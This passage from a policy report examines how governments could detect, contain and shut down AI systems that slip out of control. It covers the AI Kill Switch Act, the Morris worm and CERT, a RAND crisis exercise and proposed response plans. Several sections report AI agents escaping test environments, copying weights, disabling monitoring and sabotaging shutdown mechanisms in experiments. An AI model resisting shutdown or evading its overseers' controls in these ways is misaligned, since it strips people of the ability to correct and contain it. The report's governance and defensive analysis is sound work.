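- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
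- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Its definition is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because it covers cases where the operator could easily regain control. It could even include a purchasing agent placing an unwanted order.

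An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take steps proportionate to the incident's nature and urgency.
3. As soon as practicable, the company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and records, and tells users how the order might affect them.
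4. CISA checks that the company has complied, for example by inspecting its premises.
5. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The order remains in force in the meantime.
6. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files within 60 days.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, a much stronger incentive to comply than the Defense Production Act's maximum criminal fine of $10,000.

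The bill would make CISA the obvious agency to lead containment, since CISA would receive the reports and could enforce a shutdown. But the bill wouldn't determine who coordinates the other agencies. The FBI would still lead the investigation under Directive 41, and another agency might manage the effects on hospitals or banks.

### Other shutdown bills and their status

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers selling advanced models in the United States to have a kill switch. The bill would leave the decision to use it with companies rather than the federal government. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan study committee instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over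 superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused, arguing that another study would cause further delay. Paul's objection stopped the bill from advancing by unanimous consent but didn't defeat it.

Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block a release would not help with a model that was already running, unless the bill's final text also covered suspension.

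| Law or bill | Must developers be able to shut models down? | Who can order a shutdown? | Who receives incident reports? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | No official | Attorney General, within 72 hours | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No | No official | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; another authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force |
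| New York RAISE Act | No | No official | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Secretary of Homeland Security | Department of Homeland Security, within 15 days | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | No official | Unclear | Fast-track attempt failed in September 2026 |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, which will give him more influence over next year's agenda, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch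 as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Trahan's updated version of the bill would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal standard. If Congress overrode the state laws without naming a federal recipient for incident reports, fewer officials would hear about an incident.

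Foreign laws address shutdown less directly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This applies to a particular system, so it might stop a faulty recruitment tool but not every copy of the underlying model. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but it doesn't appear to require a full shutdown capability.

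### Applying the shutdown duty to the four cases

| Case | Would SB 1047's full shutdown have worked? | Could the AI Kill Switch Act authorise an order? |
|---|---|---|
| Escape case | Yes, while the agent still ran on machines its developer controlled | Doubtful if it escaped from a test |
| Permissions case | Yes, but it would also have stopped the model for every other customer | Yes, if the agent pursued an unintended goal |
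| In-house case | Yes, even during training | Arguably, if the company sells another covered model |
| Copies case | No | Only against the original developer |

A shutdown duty would be most useful when a model escapes. It might have shortened OpenAI's nine-day search for related models after the Hugging Face break-in, because a developer complying with SB 1047 would have needed to know which derivatives it was running before an incident.

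However, the AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered that break-in. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The department could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the department's power to update definitions doesn't extend to the definition of a covered incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* concludes that the break-in would not necessarily have activated the law.

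This is a serious flaw because many of the 2026 incidents began during testing. Congress could correct it by ending the exemption as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. The exemption would still cover developers that deliberately provoke bad behaviour in a secure laboratory.

In the permissions case, suspending one account would usually be enough. The bill allows this, so the developer wouldn't have to shut down the model for millions of other users to stop an agent from deleting one company's records.

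Whether the bill covers models used only in-house is open to interpretation. It would apply only to companies that offer a covered system to third parties, but their shutdown duty refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include unreleased models. If one of those models disabled its monitoring during ordinary work, the department could argue for an order.

In the copies case, copying the weights would be a covered incident, but an order could apply only to a company that met the revenue and third-party tests. A cloud company that had unknowingly rented servers to the copies would probably not meet those tests. SB 1047's rule for computing clusters wouldn't have solved the problem either, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training the model.

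### The case for and against mandatory shutdown

#### Who should hold the switch

Kennedy argues that companies, rather than the government, should control the kill switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). The developer knows its systems best and can act without consulting three departments. Keeping the government out also makes it harder for a president to punish a company he dislikes.

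But the developer also has commercial reasons to keep its model running. OpenAI resumed testing despite the warnings it had before the Hugging Face break-in, so a shutdown switch would have helped only if somebody had decided to use it.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would use the switch, but it is too vague about when, because an unintended goal could mean anything from a harmless mistake to a threat to the electricity grid.

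#### Mistakes and abuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a government kill switch is more likely to cause harm through misuse than to stop an emergency. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

His doubts about speed are reasonable, because an order requires a formal determination and consultation with two other officials. But a developer that has built a reliable means of shutdown can use it without waiting for an order, so the capability is useful even if the government never issues one. Even a weak minimum standard might have helped OpenAI find its models faster.

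The risk of abuse is harder to dismiss. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that June's export controls on Anthropic showed that the federal government has enormous power but no coherent legal framework for using it. The Kill Switch Act would at least provide a procedure and require a report to Congress. However, the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order, and the bill doesn't compensate a company for a mistaken shutdown. The bill also doesn't make orders expire automatically, although expiry would limit the damage from both errors and political retaliation.

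An attacker might also try to use the kill switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents the switch itself as a danger. The bill limits this risk because it gives Homeland Security no direct control over developers' servers. A hacker who broke into the department could forge an order but would still have to persuade the company to carry it out. Developers would need to protect their shutdown controls as carefully as their model weights.

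#### Hospitals and businesses that depend on the model

A shutdown could hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The financial thresholds in Lieu's bill would exclude most makers of medical software, but many of those companies may rely on a large model that the bill covers. If the developer switched off that model, their products could fail.

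Under the bill, the department must consider rules for a staged response, which would let companies slow a model down, restrict one capability, suspend it or move a service to a backup before shutting everything down. Some companies already sell tools that work in stages. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account.

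Lieu's bill mentions moving to an earlier version of the same technology as a backup. That worked for OpenAI's sycophantic update, but it would be less safe if the fault affected the whole model family. A model from another developer, or staff who could do the work without AI for a few days, would protect a hospital better.

Staging also reduces the harm from false alarms. If an agent seems to be stealing data, responders can suspend its account for an hour while they check. They should be slower to shut down a model used by thousands of hospitals, unless it is spreading or endangering lives.

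Drills would show whether a developer can shut down a model. A regulator could ask the developer to find every running copy of the model and its derivatives, then measure how long it takes to stop them on a test system. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act expressly requires such a drill, so a developer could claim to be ready without having run one.

#### Published weights

Lieu argued for urgency by pointing to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. He told CNBC in August that these models were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

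Critics could object that a shutdown law would burden the companies that keep control of their models while doing little about those that give it up. It might also encourage a developer to publish its weights to avoid the duty. But this is a reason to test a model before its weights become public rather than to leave closed models without a way to shut them down. The AI Kill Switch Act could also apply to a large company that hosts someone else's published model, because the operator doesn't have to be the developer.

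#### Models that resist being stopped

AI models have tried to avoid shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. In some of Palisade Research's experiments, published in 2025, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. Monitoring is necessary to know when to use the switch, but monitoring alone can't stop a model.

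Developers can reduce the risk of sabotage by keeping the shutdown controls outside the model's reach. MuleSoft's tool, for example, blocks the credentials an agent needs to keep working, and the company claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A developer could also cut off the servers' network connections or electricity using controls the model can't access.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a hardware version in 2024. Advanced chips would need a valid licence to run, so withdrawing the licence would cut off a model's computing power. This could eventually help even against copies of a model, provided they were running on licensed chips. It wouldn't stop copies running on the many chips already sold without such controls.

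## The 1988 Morris worm and the founding of CERT

Reporting laws help only if someone is ready to act on the reports. No agency had that job in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. Researchers, mostly from universities, stopped it within days. The US government then paid for a small team, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), to coordinate the response to future incidents. CERT became a model for hundreds of other teams, and some experts want an equivalent for AI.

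### How the worm spread

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help, on 2 November 1988. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its origin.

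Morris made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy, because too many copies would slow the computer down and reveal the worm. He feared that administrators would block the worm by faking a "yes", so he had it copy itself one time in seven even after a "yes". But he underestimated how often the worm would return to the same computer, and copies piled up until many machines froze or crashed. Morris meant the worm to spread widely, but he hadn't expected it to disable the computers it reached.

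A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Second Circuit ruled that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. The ruling helps prosecutors less against an AI developer whose agent breaks into a computer during a test, because the developer may not have intended the access either.

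Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. Newspapers reported about 6,000. *Computer Security* (1989), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, traced this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines. Applying that rate to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet gives 6,000, but the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, which is probably closer because it didn't rely on a single university. There was no official estimate, partly because no organisation was responsible for collecting the information.

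The same researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range is too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses totalling $172,500.

### Who stopped it

The first reports came in at about 9 p.m. on the Wednesday. By early Thursday, researchers at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, had captured copies of the worm and begun to analyse them. Berkeley sent out a first repair before 6 a.m. By Friday evening the worm was gone from most sites.

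Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reconstructed the response hour by hour. He was a computer scientist at Purdue University, and he forwarded Berkeley's warning to more than 30 administrators on Thursday morning. His contacts grew into a mailing list with over 300 recipients. These researchers worked quickly because many already knew one another, but their information travelled unevenly:

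- A friend of Morris posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday. The network was so clogged that they took more than 24 hours to get through.
- Berkeley and MIT knew that the first repair was not enough on its own, but didn't publicise this. Purdue found out over 12 hours later, when repaired machines became infected again.
- Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the repairs.

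Government staff had a small role in the response, according to a review meeting that the National Security Agency's computer security centre hosted on 8 November. But according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, two scientists at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, led it. They helped researchers check repairs and pass them on, which is close to what CERT later did. However, they had no formal responsibility for the whole network, and GAO found that users didn't know whom to report the worm to.

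One agency, the Defense Communications Agency, did use its authority. It ran Milnet, an unclassified military network, and blocked mail between Milnet and the research network Arpanet for almost a day. It could do this without asking anyone because it controlled the connection.

### What CERT could and could not do

Six days after the worm appeared, Scherlis and Squires proposed a response team staffed around the clock. On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the Defense Department, and they agreed to set up the team there. DARPA announced the team on 6 December, according to the insurance publication Claims Journal (2015). A second break-in on 29 November, to which Spafford attributes CERT's creation, probably added urgency to the plan agreed two weeks earlier.

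CERT started with a five-person coordination centre and more than 100 outside specialists on call. Its job was to coordinate emergency responses, collect and share information about software flaws and repairs, and promote better security. When announcing CERT, DARPA (1988) explained that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house for so many different systems. In a CERT message, DeHart (1989) promised a single point of contact, available 24 hours a day.

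CERT could not make anyone follow its advice, so a university could ignore a warning and a software company could delay a repair. The auditors wrote that CERT "has no authority", and its staff knew they would have to earn the community's trust.

### The missing focal point

GAO supported CERT but thought the internet also needed a "security focal point". It recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group of the agencies that funded research networks. The group would set policy and direction for the whole internet, for instance on how companies should distribute repairs, and make sure the new response teams worked together. This would have let the government set direction before an incident, which CERT had no role in doing.

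The White House science office didn't intend to follow the recommendation, and GAO closed it as "Not Implemented". In May 2000, after the ILOVEYOU virus, GAO again called for better alerts and coordination in its testimony *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000). Brock, who testified, had also directed the 1989 audit.

More response teams followed CERT. The Department of Energy began building its own in February 1989, and in 1990 several teams formed an international forum, FIRST, to share information. NIST published its first guide to incident response in 1991, according to Nelson. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security modelled a national team, US-CERT, on CERT. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, took over US-CERT's work and now also supports the original centre at Carnegie Mellon.

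### The argument for an AI counterpart

In July 2023, two deans at Carnegie Mellon proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team modelled on CERT (Krishnan and Hebert, 2023, *Back to the future*). The team would catalogue AI incidents, advise on responses and run a voluntary testing scheme. The deans had an interest in the proposal because their university hosts CERT and might have hosted the new team too.

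The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president and whose members included Krishnan, recommended a similar team that October. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) proposed that the Commerce Department lead the team's funding, with support from departments such as Defense and Energy. The committee noted that CERT had basic capabilities within several months because it was set up inside an existing institute.

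The case for copying CERT can be set out as an argument:

1. In 1988 a new kind of software incident had no agency in charge.
2. A trusted coordinator without legal powers was enough to fix this.
3. AI incidents are similar in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore, AI needs a trusted coordinator without legal powers.

Although neither proposal states outright that such a coordinator would be enough, both rely on CERT as an example of success, and neither includes powers over developers.

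#### Was nobody in charge?

This was true in 1988, but today a US developer with an escaped AI agent could call CISA, the FBI, CAISI or the NSA, and may also have to report to a state office. A new coordinator would only add another contact unless it replaced some of these or connected them.

#### Was a coordinator enough?

CERT was useful, since organisations wouldn't have copied its model so widely if it had failed. By the time Communications of the ACM profiled it, CERT had built secure channels to about 800 software developers, and FIRST had 313 member teams in 68 countries.

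CERT didn't exist until after researchers had stopped the worm, so the episode doesn't show that a coordinator was enough. The people responding in 1988 also had all the power they needed. Each site could disconnect or repair its own computers, and the Defense Communications Agency could close its own links. CERT didn't need the authority to shut down a machine because the person it was advising could do so.

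Advice alone was eventually not enough, even within the government. Congress later gave the Department of Homeland Security the power to order civilian agencies to fix their systems, and CISA issues its emergency directives under that power.

#### Are AI incidents similar?

No hostile government was behind the Morris worm or the AI break-ins of 2026. In both cases, the people responsible failed to predict what their software would do once it was running. Expertise was scattered in 1988, as it is now among developers, universities, security companies and government institutes.

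The worm was much more predictable than an AI agent, however. Morris had written its four attack methods in advance: flaws in two common programs, password guessing, and a feature that let trusted computers connect without a password. Researchers at Purdue found that creating a folder with a particular name would block the worm. An agent blocked in this way may look for another way in. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) attributes the new problems mainly to agents' autonomy and advanced hacking skills. Japan AISI warns that patches and fixed procedures are not enough because an AI system's behaviour can change while it is running.

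Anyone with an infected computer could also capture the worm and study it. Teams at MIT and Berkeley had each turned it back into readable code by Friday morning. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program*, participants in the review meeting later decided not to distribute that code. By then, several groups understood how the worm worked. Hugging Face, by contrast, could record what OpenAI's agents did on its servers but couldn't examine the model. OpenAI had the weights and the fullest logs.

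The victims in 1988 could repair their computers without Morris, whose warning came too late, but they often needed the companies that made their software. Berkeley normally supplied its source code, the human-readable version of a program, so a skilled administrator could fix a flaw directly. Most companies kept their source code secret. More than a month after the worm, several reportedly still hadn't supplied repairs. Officials at one major company said they had to prepare about a dozen versions of each repair and check them carefully for new flaws. In the later break-ins, intruders got into computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory while it was waiting for a company to fix a known flaw.

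The 1988 response was therefore slowest where it depended on companies with information nobody else had. The response to an AI incident depends on such companies much more. Participants at NIST's May workshop stressed that responders need access to useful evidence, MeriTalk reported. A coordinator without powers could only ask companies for that evidence.

A developer might be more willing to give that evidence to a body that couldn't punish it. Scherlis said CERT's founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so voluntary access is possible, but OpenAI also set the limits of their review. The chance of getting more evidence is a good reason to keep the coordinator separate from whoever can order a shutdown, but someone still needs that power. *A proposal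 for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours and involve the agency in containment.

The CERT model fits some of the four cases better than others. In the escape case, a coordinator could warn other possible victims and help them block the agent, but the developer would have to stop it. In the permissions case, a coordinator could tell companies using the same agent about a shared flaw. The model fits the in-house case worst, because no outsider has anything to report. The copies case is most like the worm, since the copies run on other people's machines and each cloud company can switch off its own. A coordinator could tell those companies what to look for, if someone could recognise the copies.

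### What already exists

The Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in November 2023, a month after NAIAC's recommendation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* explains that the team analyses AI threats and security incidents and accepts reports through the same website as CERT. The team works with sponsors in the Defense and Homeland Security departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*.

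AISIRT focuses on security, so it is narrower than the team NAIAC wanted, but it could still help with a suspected control incident. In the talk *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, AISIRT's technical lead, McIlvenny, offered advice on telling a design defect from poisoned training data or an attack. Responders would need to know the cause before deciding whether other copies of a model were dangerous.

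In July 2026 the institute's researchers and outside partners launched FLARE-AI, a free website where anyone can report a flaw in an AI system. Users choose where to send the report, such as the developer, a government agency or CERT. CERT and AISIRT can then check whether other products have the same weakness and alert their makers. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people usually report a flaw to one company without checking whether others share it.

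Other bodies are adapting the same model. China's national computer emergency team and the standards committee TC260 jointly published the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). NIST plans a community of AI incident specialists who would hold exercises and share lessons, much like FIRST, which serves computer security teams.

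AISIRT could have served as the shared contact that OpenAI and Hugging Face lacked in July, and asked each major developer whether the unidentified agent was its own. But it couldn't have required OpenAI to answer, hand over its logs or stop the model.

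## Exercises, response plans and candidates for the lead

A response team such as CERT can give good advice, but in a crisis someone has to choose between incompatible options. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise on a loss-of-control crisis and found that players could not settle on a response until they knew who or what had attacked. Researchers have published several response plans, but most leave open which agency should lead.

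### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour exercise, each with different people. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

The scenario had two turns:

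1. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

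The second turn is an extreme version of the copies case. The players found the first turn difficult for a different reason. Each possible culprit called for a different policy towards China.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and deter further moves, for example against Taiwan | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
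| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly across borders | Essential partner |

A wrong guess could therefore start a confrontation with the country whose help the United States most needed. Players in all four runs wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

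In every run, players wanted to shut down the machines at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would have needed help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telephone and internet services, so responders would need a separate way to talk to each other.

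Players in two runs also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The mix varied a lot between runs. Analysts made up 11 of the 12 players in the third run, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. The main concerns came up every time despite this variation, which is reassuring. But RAND chose many of the players for their interest in AI policy, and it wrote the scenario to explore loss of control. The results show what such a crisis would demand of officials, but they don't measure how likely one is.

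The exercise also provides little evidence about which agency should lead, because a White House committee was in charge from the start. Nobody had to take the first call or persuade another department to hand over control. Smith and colleagues' list of the departments they invited officials from doesn't include Homeland Security, which contains both CISA and FEMA.

### What the response plans propose

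#### Finding out early

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) focus on detection in *AI Emergency Preparedness* because they think the best time to act is before a model becomes uncontrollable. They want an agency such as CISA or the AI Safety Institute to regularly interview employees at the leading developers. They also propose placing inspectors inside the companies, as is done at nuclear power stations, and setting up a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. A new AI emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers.

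Within 48 hours of detecting a model that was rapidly improving itself, the government would halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. The president and senior advisers would make later decisions. This timetable is ambitious, because OpenAI spent nine days searching for its own models in July and the government has no clear legal power to halt a company's development work.

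*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to decide in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case" with claims and evidence that the model didn't pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, even if nobody was harmed. For example, if a developer claimed that its model would not act outside human control, then discovered an agent evading its monitors, that would be an incident.

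Under Ortega's proposal, the developer would have 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency, which would coordinate emergency containment if necessary. Afterwards, the agency could examine the model and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega bases these powers on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

Ortega acknowledges that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests the agency could review each case before release. His proposal covers only models that are already public, which is a bigger problem for loss of control because it would exclude many of the 2026 incidents. He says developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use, which would close much of this gap.

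#### Containing the system

Somani and colleagues divide the work among governments, developers and AI safety institutes, but put nobody in charge. Governments would set criteria for detecting a loss of control, track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting. Developers would write and practise escalation protocols, and prepare containment measures that they could use quickly. AI safety institutes would help to coordinate across borders.

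Gruetzemacher argues that the type of incident should determine who, if anyone, has to give an order. In what he calls an accidental loss of control, the danger comes from interactions between systems, such as many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers here, like the rules that pause stock trading during a crash, and says the systems should disconnect by default if a circuit-breaker fails.

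In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately undermines human control. In such cases, Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise each step, with more senior officials approving more drastic measures. He generally opposes automatic triggers for the most extreme measures because a false alarm could shut down the electricity supply.

This distinction helps narrow down what a lead agency is for. Someone has to design, test and reset a circuit-breaker, but it can trip without human action, whereas escalation needs a person with authority. However, responders may not know which type of incident they face, like RAND's players in the first turn. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, yet they also got around the controls meant to contain them. It would be sensible for circuit-breakers to respond to behaviour that monitors can measure, such as an agent copying model weights, so that they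 work before anyone has determined the motive.

#### Assigning the lead in advance

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a government must be able to do, because nobody can reliably predict which AI crisis will happen. It collects 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each scenario, it assesses whether a given government capability would be useful, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it.

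In some of the paper's loss-of-control scenarios, the response depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, so a government missing any one of those 12 might fail. Coordination was useful under almost every strategy considered and is also relatively cheap. The paper therefore recommends choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, and if possible a specific office within it.

These results are tentative because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had identified, rated each at most twice, and did the rating itself. The recommendation doesn't depend much on the ratings, though, because choosing an office and publishing its telephone number would cost little even if they turned out to be wrong.

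The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) comes closest to naming a lead. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2025) recommends making CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, the "interagency lead for AI risks", while a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate policy. But CNAS proposes this role to keep the government informed about AI. For incident response, it recommends closer links between agencies, regular exercises with companies, and reviews after each incident, but doesn't say who would take command. CNAS (2025) also wants CISA's updated playbooks to define an "AI incident" broadly enough to include system failures that endanger infrastructure or national security.

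| Plan | Who receives the warning? | Who handles containment? | Does it name a lead for the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A hotline and a new emergency unit | The federal government | No, but it calls for clearer responsibilities |
| Ortega | A government agency, within 24 hours | The same agency coordinates | No |
| Somani and colleagues | Governments, through reporting channels | Mainly developers | No |
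| Gruetzemacher | Outside the plan's scope | Automatic systems, or officials of increasing seniority | No |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Not specified | A lead chosen for each class of crisis | No, but it says governments should choose one in advance |
| CNAS | CAISSI, for information about AI risks | Agencies and companies together | No |

It makes sense not to name a specific agency, because some of the plans are meant for several countries and US institutions keep changing. Anyone who wrote a plan around the AI Safety Institute in 2024 would have had to update the institute's name twice by October 2026. But a developer can't learn whom to call from a plan that mentions only "a government agency".

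### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Legal power over a private developer | Technical skill | Access to developers | Speed | Most suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Cannot order a model shut down | Strong on intrusions, weaker on model behaviour | Cyber reports and voluntary partnerships | Fast if invited | Helping victims |
| FEMA | None | Little knowledge of AI | Few regular contacts | Fast at moving people and supplies | Consequence management |
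| FBI | Can search and seize with a warrant | Strong on tracing attackers | Can compel evidence through the courts | Hours or days if it needs a warrant | Investigation |
| CAISSI | None | Specialises in advanced models, but has a small budget | Voluntary agreements | Fast for models it already knows | Technical advice |
| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | Borrows from its members' agencies | Direct contact with company leaders | Fast to call a company, but has no known duty staff | Setting reporting rules |
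| White House group | The president's emergency powers, with their limits | Borrows from agencies | Can reach any chief executive | Fast once officials recognise a crisis | Settling disputes and approving drastic steps |
| New agency | Whatever Congress grants | Would have to recruit | Could have a legal right to inspect | Slow to create, potentially fast afterwards | Containment at the developer |

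#### CISA, the FBI and FEMA

Of the existing agencies, CISA has the best claim to lead if the incident looks like a cyberattack. It already helps victims of attackers who use AI agents, as MeriTalk reported, and it would enforce shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. The main argument against it is that it has become weaker. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported in early 2026 that CISA had effectively closed the division that worked with businesses, states and foreign governments. Some organisations that used to ask it for help had started going elsewhere. The government has since removed limits on CISA's hiring, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), but the agency will need more time to regain trust than to hire staff.

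The FBI specialises in finding out who is behind an attack, so it could do most to answer the question that held up RAND's players. It can also preserve evidence that a developer might prefer to delete. But a developer that fears prosecution will probably have its lawyers check every answer when responders need its engineers to speak freely. The FBI is therefore better suited to leading the investigation than the whole response.

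FEMA has more practice than any other candidate at coordinating many agencies in a disaster. It could run the response well once the main problem was getting power, food and medical care to people. But in the first hours of an escape, it would pass questions about the model to someone else.

#### CAISSI

CAISI is the candidate most likely to understand why a model misbehaved and whether related models might do the same. However, CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) puts CAISI's annual budget at roughly $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. Independent analyses recommend between $59 million and $100 million for CAISI.

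More money would let CAISSI keep specialists on call, but if it were put in command, it could lose the voluntary cooperation it relies on. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed a need for better information-sharing requirements. If Congress made reporting mandatory, CAISSI would have less to lose by taking on a bigger role.

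#### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House

The Super Intelligence Force has already told a developer how to respond to an incident. After Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, officials immediately told the company to help the affected organisations, fix their systems and prevent a repeat, according to the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Anthropic had good reason to cooperate, so the case doesn't show whether the Force could compel a company that refused.

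The Force has a stronger claim to lead while Clayton is also filling in as National Cyber Director. Townhall reported that he took over after Trump removed Sean Cairncross in November. In an emergency, one person could therefore speak for the intelligence agencies, the Force and the White House's cyber office. But this arrangement should be temporary, because Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the permanent director. Clayton would also find it hard to run a fast-moving response while holding three jobs.

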